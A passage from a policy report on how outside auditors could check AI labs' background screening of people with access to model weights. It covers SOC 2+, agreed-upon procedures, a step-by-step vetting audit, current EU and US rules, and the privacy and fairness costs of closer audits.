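An AI lab can get a closer test without joining a German or British scheme by asking its SOC 2 auditor to cover extra criteria in the same report, an arrangement accountants often call SOC 2+. Suppliers to hospitals use it to add health-care security rules. A lab could add C5's screening criterion, or write its own for people with access to weights. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), a set of procedures for auditing controls on AI services, is another possible source of criteria.

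The accountant can accept only criteria that different auditors would apply in much the same way. "Staff receive thorough background checks" is too vague, but "The company verifies identity, five years of employment and, where the law allows, criminal records in each country of residence" would probably be specific enough. The lab would also have to include the place where it stores its weights in the audited system, because otherwise the stricter criterion would cover only the people the audit already covered.

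A SOC 2+ report is still an auditor's opinion, so the auditor may test only a sample and may decide that a failure is too small to matter.

An agreed-upon-procedures engagement avoids both problems. The lab and the accountant, perhaps with a customer or a regulator, agree on exact steps. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The accountant normally applies no materiality threshold, so if three of 40 files lack a date, the report includes that finding and the reader decides whether it is alarming.

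The steps must be specific enough to leave little to the accountant's judgement, but the accountant doesn't certify that they were the right ones. A lab can therefore get a spotless report by choosing easy steps. If the step were "Confirm that each employee has a background check on file", the report could show 40 passes without revealing what the checks contained.

For access to weights, agreed procedures seem the better choice. Few people have access, the questions are factual, and a reader who cares about one person in 40 gains little from an opinion that the controls were sound as a whole. An opinion is more useful to a customer who has hundreds of suppliers and no time to interpret a list of findings.

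### A procedure for people who can copy the weights

The lab could agree on the following steps with an accountant. They turn this report's earlier questions about whether a check is sound into questions that a person can answer from the files.

1. **List.** Take the names of everyone who could copy the weights at any time in the year directly from the systems that store them. Add the people who can grant that access. Watch a lab engineer run the query, and compare the names with the lists of employees and contractors.
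2. **Identity.** For each person, find the record of who checked the identity document, when, and whether they compared it with the person face to face. Confirm that the name on the background check matches.
3. **Scope.** Write down each country where the person has lived and each employer in the past five years. Compare this with the searches and confirmations on the vendor's own website. Record every country without a search and every gap longer than 31 days, and note whether the file gives a reason.
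4. **Date.** Compare the date of the last result with the date on which the storage system first gave the person access. For someone who moved into the role, find out whether the lab reviewed the old check at the time.
5. **Decision.** Ask the vendor for all results on these people that didn't come back clear. For each one, record who decided, whether that person was the hiring manager, and whether the file gives reasons.
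6. **Repeat.** Record the date of the latest check and compare it with the lab's own interval.

Identity comes before the other questions. NHS Employers, which advises Britain's health service on recruitment, says that failing to prove identity makes all other checks invalid. It asks employers to see original documents, test whether they are genuine, meet the person and compare the details with reliable outside sources.

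At a lab where 40 people have access on an average day, the list for the whole year might contain 46 people. The accountant could report that 43 of them had a finished check before they got access, that two got access six and 19 days before their checks were finished, and that one had no check. The accountant could also report that five had lived in countries the vendor didn't search, and that an explanation was on file for four of those five. A SOC 2 auditor who drew 25 people from 1,000 new hires would learn almost none of this.

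If each file took two hours, 46 files would take a little over two working weeks. That is much longer than the half hour an ISO 27001 auditor might have for one control, but it is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computers.

The procedure doesn't test whether the vendor's result was accurate. The accountant could repeat part of the check for a few people, but a spy with a real name and a clean past would still pass.

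### What the new AI rules ask

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on this subject. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes a commitment to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to the parameters of unreleased models. An audit of a commercial product may miss these people. The Code defines the group by access, as the procedure above does, but it leaves the contents of the check open, so a lab could claim to keep this commitment with a cheap criminal records search. The chapter provides for outside security reviews in some cases, but these are not the same as having an auditor read the vetting files.

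California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders as well as outsiders. An earlier draft would have required outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement. Illinois's SB 315 does provide for audits, starting in 2028. Their value for screening will depend on the standard auditors apply. If an auditor tests a lab against the lab's own safety plan, and the plan merely promises background checks, the result will have the same weakness as METR's and CDCK's one-sentence controls.

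Researchers have proposed more thorough audits. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), discuss having an outsider assess whether a lab follows its published safety framework. They describe minimal to comprehensive versions of this review and count leaks of sensitive information among the main risks. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), want auditors to verify labs' safety and security claims using deep access to confidential information. They grade audits by the level of assurance provided, up to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If a lab claimed to vet everyone with access to its weights, such an auditor would need to see the access list and the screening files.

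A lab could offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as supporting evidence under any of these rules or proposals. It would help show that the lab has a working hiring process, but it couldn't settle whether the lab keeps the EU Code's commitment, because neither document identifies the people with access to unreleased weights or shows that the auditor looked at those people.

Lawmakers who want more can require a specific audit. Germany has done this for health care, where cloud services have needed a C5 Type 2 attestation since 1 July 2025, according to the accounting and law firm Rödl & Partner (2025). That attestation includes the named checks on staff. A law on model weights could do the same, but no existing audit covers the right people in enough detail, so someone would first have to write the criteria.

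### What a closer look costs

The first drawback is the intrusion on privacy. An outsider has to see where a person has lived and worked to test the scope of a check, and what went wrong in that person's past to test the lab's decisions. Europe's limits on handling criminal records apply to the accountant as well as the lab. The lab can reduce the intrusion by letting the accountant read files on the vendor's website without taking copies, and by hiding the details of an offence while showing that somebody reviewed it. But anonymity is difficult when the numbers are small. If the accountant reports that one of 46 people has a conviction that the lab accepted, colleagues may be able to guess who it is.

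Detailed rules can also shut out good candidates. A requirement to account for every gap of more than 31 days is easy to meet for someone who has worked for two British companies, but hard for a refugee, a carer or a researcher whose former university has closed. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so many of their applicants will have records that nobody can confirm. Under BS 7858, a failure to complete the checks doesn't necessarily mean a person is unsuitable. The standard accepts documents such as payslips and bank statements when a former employer won't answer, and allows a sworn statement to cover one gap of up to six months. An auditor who counted every explained gap as a failure would undo these allowances and push the lab towards rejecting people with complicated histories, so the procedure should report explained and unexplained gaps separately.

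C5's item on blackmail deserves particular caution. In the 1950s the US government dismissed gay officials partly on the theory that spies could blackmail them, and the dismissals gave other gay officials a stronger reason to hide. Where the law allows it, asking about debts is fairer than asking about a person's private life.

The report could help an attacker. An intelligence service could learn from the list of countries a lab doesn't search where to build a false past, and from the size of the group with access how many people it might try to recruit. These details are more sensitive than the one-sentence controls that CDCK and METR have published. The accountant could give the full findings to the lab's board and a regulator, and publish only whether each person had a check that met the agreed depth before getting access. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator to read the rest.
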